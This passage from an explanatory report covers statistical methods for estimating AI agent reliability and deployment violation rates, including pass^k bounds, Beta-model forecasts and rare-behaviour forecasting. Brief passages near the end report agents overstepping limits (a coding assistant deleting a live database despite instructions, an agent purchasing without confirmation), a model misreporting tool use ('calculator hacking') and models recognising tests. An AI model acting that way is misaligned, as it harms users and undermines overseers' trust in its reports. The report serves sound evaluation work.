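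*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the reason for stopping a test does not change a Bayesian posterior distribution, which depends only on the prior and the data. For describing a model's performance, the paper prefers rules that stop when the credible interval is narrow enough over rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis. An interval-width rule still relies on the prior, though, and does not guarantee 95% coverage for a given agent. It can also end the test early after a lucky streak, because the interval narrows faster near a perfect record. With a uniform prior, the interval is about 0.16 wide after 20 passes in 20 trials but about 0.34 wide after 16 passes in 20.

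According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), sequential methods put the effort where it can still change the result, but how much early stopping saves depends on how hard the comparison is. Two nearly equal agents may need as many trials as in a fixed test, or more. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies between tests, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that testers have to choose the acceptable margin before the test begins.

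### Putting trials where they help most

An evaluator can also give some tasks more trials than others. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. Results varied between runs on only the remaining 35 tasks, so more runs of the 93 consistent tasks would probably have changed the score very little.

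*JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, used this idea on a set of 42 tasks. The researchers first ran every task eight times with their standard set-up. They then used four fixed layouts for each task that had a low partial score and had both succeeded and failed, and one layout for every other task. These 111 trials gave a steadier overall score than 126 trials spread evenly over the tasks. However, the researchers chose the tasks using results from only one set-up, and a different robot controller might be inconsistent on different tasks.

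The best allocation depends on the metric. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derived it for pass@k, where the number of trials on a task should be proportional to

√[p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)].

For large k, this favours tasks that the model rarely solves, because they determine how much retries help. Swapping p and 1 − p gives the allocation for pass^k, √[(1 − p) × p^(2k − 1)]. For pass^8, it peaks at p = 15/16, or about 94%. Such a task should get about 39 times as many trials as one with p = 0.5, whose chance of eight successes in a row is close to zero. An evaluator estimating pass^8 should therefore run the most trials on tasks that the agent nearly always passes, even though they seem to need the least checking.

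Since p is unknown, Kazdan and colleagues used the results so far to guide the sampling, repeatedly choosing the hardest problem with the fewest attempts. On simulated data with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, this beat sampling every problem equally by a wide margin. On real data sets, they found it hard to separate the benefit of the sampling from that of their statistical model.

Choosing which tasks to repeat based on their results can also bias the score. Suppose an evaluator runs each task once, repeats only those that failed, and averages the results for each task. With p = 0.8, a task has an 80% chance of passing the first trial and scoring 1. Otherwise it gets a second trial, and its expected average is 0.4, so the expected score overall is 0.88. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using a pilot to decide how many trials each task gets, then calculating the score from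 new trials only. Averaging within each task before averaging across tasks keeps heavily repeated tasks from counting more than the others.

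## Predicting reliability beyond the trials that were run

A company that has run 20 trials of each task may want to know pass^100. No formula can estimate it without bias from only 20 trials per task. Adding tasks makes the estimates of pass^1 to pass^20 more precise, but a range of values for pass^k at any k above 20 would usually still fit the results.

### What n trials per task reveal

Suppose an evaluator runs two trials on each of many tasks. The chance that both trials of a task pass is pass^2. The chance that exactly one passes is 2 × (pass^1 − pass^2), and the chance that neither passes is 1 − 2 × pass^1 + pass^2. The chance of each result therefore depends only on pass^1 and pass^2, however many tasks the evaluator runs.

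With n trials, the chance of c successes on a randomly chosen task is the average over tasks of C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c). Expanding this gives powers of p no higher than p^n. The average of p^j over tasks is pass^j, which statisticians call the j-th *moment* of the distribution of p. So from n trials per task we can learn the first n moments and nothing else about how p varies between tasks.

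Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that for every k above n there are two distributions of p that produce identical results in n trials but have different values of pass@k. The theorem also applies to pass^k if success and failure are swapped, because 1 − pass@k is the chance that all k trials fail.

One exception is when the two trials of a task always agree. Then pass^2 equals pass^1, so every task must have p = 0 or p = 1, and pass^k is the same for every k. Singh and Singh also limit the theorem to tasks drawn at random from a larger population. For one particular task, an evaluator can still get a confidence interval for p^k by raising the ends of a confidence interval for p to the power k, although with few trials it is very wide.

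### An example with two trials

Suppose an evaluator knows that pass^1 is exactly 80% and pass^2 is exactly 70%. Two very different agents fit these figures.

- Agent A has p = 0.875 on 91.4% of the tasks and p = 0 on the rest.
- Agent B has p = 1 on 60% of the tasks and p = 0.5 on the rest.

Two trials per task aren't enough to determine pass^8, the chance that an agent passes all eight trials of a task, averaged over tasks. For example, agent A has an 87.5% chance of passing each trial on 91.4% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B always passes 60% of tasks and has a 50% chance of passing each trial on the rest. On two trials per task, both agents are expected to pass twice on 70% of tasks, once on 20% and never on 10%. But agent A's pass^8 is 0.914 × 0.875^8, or 31%, and agent B's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^8, or 60%.

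No agent with the same two figures can have a pass^8 outside this range. To see why for the lower end, consider the curve p^7, which bends upward and so never falls below its tangent line at p = 0.875. That line is 3.14p − 2.36. Multiplying both by p gives p^8 ≥ 3.14p² − 2.36p for every task, and averaging over tasks gives

pass^8 ≥ 3.14 × 0.70 − 2.36 × 0.80 = 31%.

A similar argument gives the upper end. For any k, the lower end is pass^1 × (pass^2 / pass^1)^(k − 1).

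More trials per task narrow the range. The table shows by how much for an agent whose success probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a = 4/3, b = 1/3) with the same pass^1 and pass^2. Its true pass^8 is 48.6% and its true pass^100 is 21.7%. Each row assumes that the evaluator knows pass^1 through pass^n exactly.

| Trials per task | Possible values of pass^8 | Possible values of pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
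| 1 | 16.8% to 80% | about 0% to 80% |
| 2 | 31.4% to 60.2% | about 0% to 60% |
| 3 | 43.9% to 53.7% | 0.06% to 52.5% |
| 4 | 47.1% to 49.7% | 0.4% to 45% |

Four trials per task nearly settle pass^8 for this agent but say very little about pass^100.

Ranges calculated from real results also have sampling error. With 100 tasks run twice each, each end of the range for pass^8 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Adding tasks reduces that error, but the range never becomes narrower than 31% to 60%.

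### Bounds on real data

Singh and Singh tested how wide the ranges are in practice, using a public collection of 10,000 recorded answers per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CodeContests (competitive programming). With that many answers, they could calculate the chance that 1,000 attempts at a problem all fail. They also worked out what an evaluator could have concluded from 16 or 64 attempts per problem, assuming an unlimited number of similar problems.

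| Problems and model | All 1,000 attempts fail | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, smaller model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, larger model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, larger model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, larger model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With the labels swapped, these are ranges for pass^1000. For pass^k, the gap in percentage points between the two ends of a range is usually more useful than their ratio, which Singh and Singh emphasise. The ratio is more than 2,600 for the larger model on MATH and only 1.5 on CodeContests. But an agent with a pass^1000 of 0.003% and one with 7.6% are both very likely to fail at least once in 1,000 trials, while agents with 50% and 78% differ noticeably. Measured in percentage points, CodeContests has the widest range of the four.

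The ranges from 64 attempts are encouraging, but they depend on knowing the exact share of problems with each number of successes, which can't be determined from only 100 to 150 problems. Singh and Singh also give an interval that allows for a limited number of tasks. For the smaller model on MATH, with 16 attempts on each of 128 problems, this interval typically runs from almost zero to 41.7%. They call it deliberately conservative because it uses only the share of problems with no successes.

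The same rule works for pass^k. The evaluator calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for pass^n from the share of tasks that passed all n trials, and raises its lower end to the power k/n. The upper end stays the same, because pass^k can't exceed pass^n. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on 241 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, which gives an interval of about 43% to 52% for pass^20. The interval for its pass^100 is therefore about 1.5% to 52%.

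The lower end of 1.5% would require every task to have p near 96%, which is impossible for a model that failed all 20 trials on 106 tasks. If we also use the model's 66.5% success rate on single trials, and ignore chance error in both figures, the range shrinks to between 12% and 48%. Using the success counts for every task would narrow it further.

A quick summary of the data can't predict how wide the range will be, so an evaluator has to compute the bounds for each benchmark. In a simulation with 128 problems, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest the same and changed only the 119 easier ones, which hardly affect the chance of 1,000 failures in a row. With 16 attempts per problem, the range relative to its lower end still varied by a factor of 28. The computation also needs high numerical precision. With 32 attempts, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four data sets, and with 64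 attempts, 50 digits were enough for only two.

### Fitting a model to the results

To get a single figure instead of a range, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution of p. Many researchers have done this by calculating pass@k for each k up to n, plotting the results on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues note that the plotted points are not independent, because they all come from the same success counts. They add that the points differ in accuracy and that the curve may straighten only at k far beyond the data. In their tests, these lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

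Their own method fits a Beta distribution directly to the success counts. For any parameters a and b, a formula gives the probability of c successes in n attempts on a randomly chosen problem. A numerical search finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and the fitted distribution then gives pass@k for any k. The number of attempts can differ between problems, which allows the adaptive sampling described earlier.

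Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem from each of several models, and used a small part of them to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts had a lower mean squared error than those of earlier methods for nearly every model and budget, in some cases more than ten times lower.

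In a simulation with 256 attempts across 64 problems and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error at k = 1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with even sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling. An older way of fitting a Beta distribution had errors of 17 and 5 points, respectively. But an even spread is a Beta distribution with a = b = 1, so the simulation matched the model's assumption exactly. On a real benchmark, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge, more attempts bring the forecast closer to that of the best-fitting Beta distribution, but that forecast may differ from the truth.

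Singh and Singh measured how large that difference can be. They fitted Beta distributions to the results expected from 64 attempts on an unlimited number of problems, so any remaining error came from the assumed shape and not from luck. The forecast chance that 1,000 attempts would all fail was 8.7% for the smaller model on MATH, against 6.6% estimated from the full 10,000 attempts. For the larger model it was 4.3% against 3.0% on MATH, and 72.3% against 68.1% on CodeContests. (The CodeContests figure is below the 71.3% in the table because this estimate allows for a small chance of success on the 87 problems that the model never solved.)

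On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate after 1,000 attempts was 0.001%, while the estimated rate was 0.21%, about 200 times higher. All of the estimated failure came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to those 126 problems gives almost no probability to one this hard. Someone who only wants to know pass@1000 would hardly notice the error, because both rates put it above 99.7%.

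Verine and colleagues tested their hierarchical priors, the empirical Bayes approach described earlier, on CodeContests and two sets of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Some of these priors use *zero inflation*, which allows a share of tasks to have a success probability p of exactly 0. Zero inflation was particularly informative where many success probabilities were close to zero. The method also estimates how much further attempts would raise pass@k, but that estimate depends on the fitted prior.

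### From pass@k to pass^k

An evaluator can use these methods for pass^k by counting failures instead of successes. In the adaptive version, each new trial then goes to the task with the fewest failures so far, and zero inflation becomes "one inflation", a group of tasks on which the agent never fails. Kazdan and colleagues' AdvBench data needs no conversion because a "success" there is a harmful answer, so 1 − pass@k is already the chance that the model behaves acceptably k times in a row.

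For large k, pass^k depends almost entirely on the tasks with p close to 1, and a few trials are usually not enough to tell these tasks apart.

| Failure rate on a task | Chance of passing all 10 trials | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

With ten trials, a task that fails once in 100 attempts usually looks the same as one that fails once in 1,000, yet their pass^100 values are 54 points apart. As a rough guide, Singh and Singh suggest that forecasts are least certain when many tasks have failure rates between about 1/k and 1/n, here between 1% and 10%. Such tasks often pass all n trials but are likely to fail at least once in k. This guide is only a warning sign, because in their simulation the width of the forecast range also depended on the other tasks.

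A statistical model must therefore assume what the trials don't show about the most reliable tasks, and different models make different assumptions. All five distributions in the next table have a pass^1 of 80% and a pass^2 of 70%. The probit model, which converts a normally distributed number into a probability, comes from *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026). Liu studied how taking a majority vote over a language model's repeated answers improves accuracy, and found that two answers per question leave the same kind of ambiguity.

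| Assumed distribution of p | pass^8 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible (agent A) | 31.4% | about 0% |
| Probit model | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| Beta distribution | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| 30% of tasks never fail, Beta distribution for the rest | 50.6% | 34.2% |
| Highest possible (agent B) | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The probit and Beta models give nearly the same forecasts, even for pass^100, but this is weak evidence for either model because both are smooth curves that don't allow for a group of tasks on which the agent never fails. If a third of the requests are simple enough that the agent always handles them correctly, both forecasts of pass^100 are far too low.

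Evaluators can also extrapolate from the overall success rate alone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's progress through a task as a chain of steps, calculates the overall chance of success R from the chain, and sets pass^k to R^k. According to the paper, R^k is only a lower limit if repeated runs share hidden conditions, such as the same prompt template, cached data or task difficulty.

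### Bounds or models

Bounds require few assumptions, and they show how much of a forecast comes from the data and how much from the model. But they are often too wide to help a company make a decision, as with a range of 12% to 48% for Claude Opus 5's pass^100. Part of the width comes from allowing for extreme cases such as agent B, whose tasks all have a p of exactly 1 or exactly 0.5. No real benchmark looks like that, so giving such cases less weight is reasonable.

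Models use that kind of knowledge to give a usable figure. For Opus 5, a Beta distribution fitted to pass^1 and pass^20 gives a pass^100 of 40%. Beta models have forecast well on several real data sets, which is a reason to trust this estimate. However, pass^100 depends on a part of the distribution that the trials barely reach, so a model can fit all the observed counts and still be badly wrong about pass^100. The GSM8K result is an example, although the error there was small in percentage points.

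Forecasts become much less reliable as they extend further beyond the trials that were run. Predicting pass^8 from four trials per task is fairly safe, because the bounds are already narrow in the example above, but a prediction of pass^100 from the same trials depends mostly on the assumed statistical model. Adaptive sampling gives better data about the tasks that matter most, but Singh and Singh note that it can't estimate pass^k precisely for very large k without further assumptions.

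Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, bounds and model forecasts separately, and treat a forecast as one possible answer that depends on its assumptions. Milletarì and Kundu refer readers interested in forecasts to Pahan Dewasurendra's 2026 manuscript "Extrapolation is an assumption". Forecasts also need error bars. Bowyer and colleagues argue that error bars for pass@k over a whole data set should come from a hierarchical Bayesian model, and say it is unclear how to construct a comparable interval from the central limit theorem. The Bayesian interval accounts for uncertainty about a and b but not for the possibility that the distribution isn't a Beta.

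### Testing a forecast on held-out trials

An evaluator can test a model by hiding some trials from it. With 20 trials per task, for example, the evaluator could:

1. Choose three trials of each task at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use the fitted model to predict pass^15.
3. Calculate the unbiased estimate of pass^15 from the other 17 trials and compare the two.

Predicting pass^15 from 3 trials is a fivefold extrapolation, the same as predicting pass^100 from 20 trials. The evaluator should repeat the test with different random splits and compare several models. If the trials ran on different days, holding out whole days also tests whether the forecast stays accurate when the model provider's servers change. Testing whether the forecast applies to new tasks requires holding out tasks as well.

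A model that predicts well at k = 15 can still be wrong at k = 100. The forecasts of the three models in the middle of the table differ by less than three points at k = 8, and the standard error of a pass^8 estimate from eight held-out trials on each of 507 tasks is about 2.2 points. A test at k = 8 would probably accept all three models, although their forecasts of pass^100 range from 19% to 34%.

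The best check is to run a random sample of tasks all the way to the target k. The evaluator can stop running a task at its first failure, because that task can no longer pass all 100 trials. For the agent with the Beta distribution above, this would reduce the average from 100 trials per task to 32. Checking 50 tasks would take about 1,600 trials instead of 5,000 and would estimate pass^100 with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The share of tasks with no failures after each trial also gives an unbiased estimate of that point on the reliability curve, up to k = 100.

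## From test results to failures in deployment

Even an exact value of pass^100 would describe only 100 repeats of the same task. A company that deploys an agent serves many different customers and wants to know how often the agent will fail them or break the policy. That depends on what the customers request and on V, the number of conversations the agent handles over a stated period.

### Eight trials of one task and eight customers

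*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system from PayPal that simulates customers with different personalities. Its example for explaining pass^k is an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials. The paper calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% and describes this as the chance that "8 users in a row all have a good experience".

That reading has two problems. The 2.2% is very uncertain because it comes from only ten trials. And pass^8 describes one task repeated eight times, but eight customers in a row usually bring different requests.

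Let wᵢ be the share of customers who bring request type i, and pᵢ the agent's success probability on it. A customer who arrives at random succeeds with probability

μ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

and if the conversations are independent, the chance that eight such customers all succeed is μ^8.

For the same mix of requests, pass^8 is never lower than μ^8, so treating it as the chance of success with eight customers in a row can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 trials on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. But their average success rates are nearly equal, so either model has only about a 0.002% chance of succeeding with all of 20 customers whose tasks are chosen at random.

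### Expected violations at a given volume

The same weighting gives the number of violations to expect. If the agent breaks a rule in a share fᵢ of the conversations of type i, then

expected violations = V × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) = V × f̄,

where f̄ is the average violation rate over the company's own mix of requests. This formula holds even if violations come in clusters. The chance of no violations at all is

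(1 − f̄)^V, or roughly e^(−V × f̄),

and this second formula does need independent conversations.

Here is an invented shop with 100,000 conversations a month.

| Request type | Share of conversations | Violation rate | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 70% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Returns | 25% | 0.2% | 50 |
| Refund to a different card | 5% | 4% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.257% | 257 |

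The chance of completing 1,000 conversations without a violation is about 8%, and for 100,000 it is effectively zero. A benchmark with equal numbers of tasks of each type would show an average violation rate of 1.4%, which projects to about 1,400 violations in 100,000 conversations, more than five times too many. The evaluator has to weight each task type's violation rate by its share of the company's traffic before multiplying by V, the number of conversations.

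The projection also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each model 9,000 times over 90 prompts and multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of requests. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of runs. Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of runs. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

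Some violations are also more serious than others. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the violation rate by the average severity of a violation, scored 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

### When the tests found no violations

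After n trials without a violation, multiplying the exact limit behind the rule of three by V gives a 95% upper limit on expected violations:

V × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)), or about 3V/n.

After 200 clean trials, the agent could still have a violation rate as high as 1.49%, or about 1,490 violations in 100,000 conversations. That upper limit falls to about 100 violations after 3,000 clean trials, and to one after about 300,000.

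The formula assumes that the trials follow the same mix of requests as the traffic. If they don't, the limit can be much higher, because all the undetected violations could be in a common request type that the tests barely covered. With nᵢ clean trials on request type i, the limit is about

3V × (the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ).

Suppose the evaluator splits the 200 trials equally over ten request types, and one of them makes up 40% of the traffic. That type has had only 20 trials, so its violation rate could be as high as 13.9%. The limit for 100,000 conversations rises from 1,490 violations to about 5,560. Dividing the trials in proportion to traffic brings the limit back to 1,490.

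### Thinly spread and concentrated failures

Two agents with the same average violation rate can be very different to manage. The table compares two such agents for a company with 100 equally common request types. The first agent breaks a rule in 1% of conversations of every type. The second always breaks a rule on one type and never on the other 99.

| | Thinly spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
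| Expected violations in 100,000 conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that eight random customers see no violation | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Chance of eight clean trials on a random request type | 92.3% | 99% |
| Chance that 30 trials on each of ten types find a violation | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that 3 trials on each of 100 types find a violation | 95% | 100% |
| Chance that 300 random real conversations include a violation | 95% | 95% |
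| Violations avoided by sending the worst type to staff | 10 | 1,000 |

The concentrated agent is easier to repair because, as Rabanser and colleagues noted, developers can find the faulty request type and put a guardrail around it. But a benchmark that leaves out that type will never reveal the problem, no matter how many trials developers run.

For the agent whose violations are spread thinly across requests, almost any set of 300 trials will include a violation. The developer will struggle to learn from it, because ten reruns of the same request have only a 10% chance of showing the violation again. No single request type accounts for more than 10 of the 1,000 violations, so the fix has to cover every conversation. The company could enforce the rule in software where possible, or have a second model check each action before it takes effect.

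Real agents fall between these extremes. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of 19 combinations of task and customer personality. The agent completed every run of two tasks, paying bills and withdrawing money to a bank. When customers asked whether they were eligible for a refund, it failed one or two of the 16 runs with each personality. One failure lowers the unbiased estimate of pass^8 to 50%, and two lower it to 23%.

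These results show where to look first, but 16 runs are too few to measure the difference well. After one failure in 16, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for pass^8 runs from 6% to 99%. The paper calls the two tasks without failures "perfectly reliable", but 16 runs of each combination are too few to show that, even with no failures.

### Forecasting violations too rare to observe

Some violations are so rare that a test of practical size will probably contain none, yet a large deployment will produce them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a bad output even if it produced none in the test. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, which plays the same role as f for a single task.

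The method has four steps:

1. Estimate f for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each f to a score, −ln(−ln f), which rises as f rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to shares too small for the test set to contain, such as 1 query in 100,000.

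The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this scale.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an f of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has an f of at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln f falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. On the line, −ln f falls by the same factor with each further tenfold step in rarity, so 1 query in 10,000 should have an f of at least 4.6%, and 1 in 100,000 at least 12.9%.

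To estimate the risk of a whole deployment, the evaluator draws a value of f for each of its V queries from the measured and extrapolated distribution. The chance of at least one bad output is then

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_V).

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers calculated how likely several models were to reply to each query with one specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries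 to forecast 90,000.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to launch. Even so, a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could predict 20 violations when 200 occur.

The experiments differ from customer service. A model can calculate the probability of one fixed sentence in a single pass, but not that of a ten-turn conversation with tool calls, so the evaluator has to run each request many times. Jones and colleagues tried this with single replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were still accurate, but the test took about a million outputs.

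They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, another test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare violation rate directly, without extending a line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often. It samples replies from the unsafe version and multiplies each harmful reply by

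(probability of the reply from the real model) / (probability of the reply from the unsafe model).

The average, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the real model's rate of harmful replies. The paper reports estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling at that rate, 500 replies would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

This method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. It also estimates the rate for one query at a time, so the company still needs a representative set of queries. The correction factor is a product over every token, so in a long conversation a few samples can dominate the average.

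Other shortcuts can introduce bias. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examined two methods for estimating an agent's success rate on tasks it rarely completes. One splits the task into subtasks and combines their success rates, and the other gives the agent help from a human expert and adjusts the estimate for that help. Both gave less variable estimates than plain repeated trials but tended to underestimate the true rate. The same error in an estimate of policy violations would make the agent look safer than it is.

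*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its highest risk scores more accurately.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing and the observer has no earlier evidence about it, they calculate the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing as

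t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so the engineers would need to see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion.

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same formula for trials. Under this rule, an agent with 200 clean trials has about an even chance of completing 200 more without a violation, and about a 0.2% chance of completing 100,000 more. By the rule of three, showing that the violation rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, roughly 17 times the number of conversations in the Thinkingbox study.

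Strong earlier evidence can shorten the test, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who can test for only a thousand hours and want to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially have to believe that figure before they start testing.

Fixing violations as they appear removes less risk each time, because frequent faults show up first and the ones that remain are rare. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

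When a developer rewrites an agent's instructions after a violation, the change can introduce a new fault that only further testing would reveal. Earlier trials without violations are therefore weaker evidence about the new version than about the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject nearly twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results then depends more on whether the test software and the grader are trustworthy. For an agent, this means three million simulated conversations would mostly measure its behaviour with the simulated user, as judged by the grader.

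### What breaks the projection

Multiplying a measured rate by V assumes that deployment resembles the test in every way that affects the rate. Simulated customers are often easier to deal with than real ones, as the human comparisons described earlier showed, and the resulting error in the measured rate carries over to the projection. Real customers may also copy a phrase that got someone else a forbidden refund, which would raise the violation rate even though the agent hasn't changed.

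The mix of requests can also change. In the invented shop above, if a product recall raises the share of refunds to a different card from 5% to 15%, and order-status questions fall to 60%, the expected number of violations rises from 257 to 656. New types of request have no measured violation rate.

A model update can invalidate the measured rates. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks attach every reliability claim to one exact configuration, including the model version, tools, access rights and operating environment. Each claim would have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it, such as a new model, an additional tool or a weaker control. Small changes matter too, since *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-meant additions to a prompt improved some kinds of behaviour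 and worsened others.

Correlated failures leave the expected number of violations unchanged but make the actual number much less predictable. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day for 100 days with an average violation rate of 0.1%, so the company expects 100 violations. If violations are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. But if the cause is a fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and affects every conversation that day, there is about a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Tests run on a day without the fault would not detect it.

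Hsu and colleagues describe a source of such faults in banks where staff build many agents on one shared platform. An overly permissive access template would affect every agent at once, and testing each agent separately would not show the combined risk.

Rabanser and colleagues list cases in which agents failed in use after doing well in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases don't show how common such failures are, because nobody reports the conversations that went well.

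### Forecasts compared with production

The most direct evidence on how well tests predict deployment comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply before its release. An automatic grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

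The forecasts were informative but often wrong by a factor of two or more. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had used before. That comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour for which both methods gave a forecast.

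A high correlation is easier to get when some behaviours are far more common than others. A stricter test is whether the forecast is more accurate than assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before the researchers saw the outcomes, the simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A company that measured its violation rate last month should therefore treat that rate as a serious forecast, and rely more on simulation when it changes the model.

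The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system. With those removed, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

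Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations.

Simulated conversations that start from real ones are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than standard evaluations are. GPT-5.2, judging whether each record came from a test or from real use, labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so rates from obviously artificial tasks may not carry over to customers.

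These results are for single replies from a general chat assistant, so they don't show how accurate a forecast would be for a policy-bound agent that changes records. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on data that has since changed. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When it had access to the original session, a copy of the code and past tool responses, among other aids, another model could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. A shop could do something similar by restoring its database to the state it was in when the customer wrote.

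OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the method before releases, alongside targeted tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. But Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Reviewing a sample of real conversations

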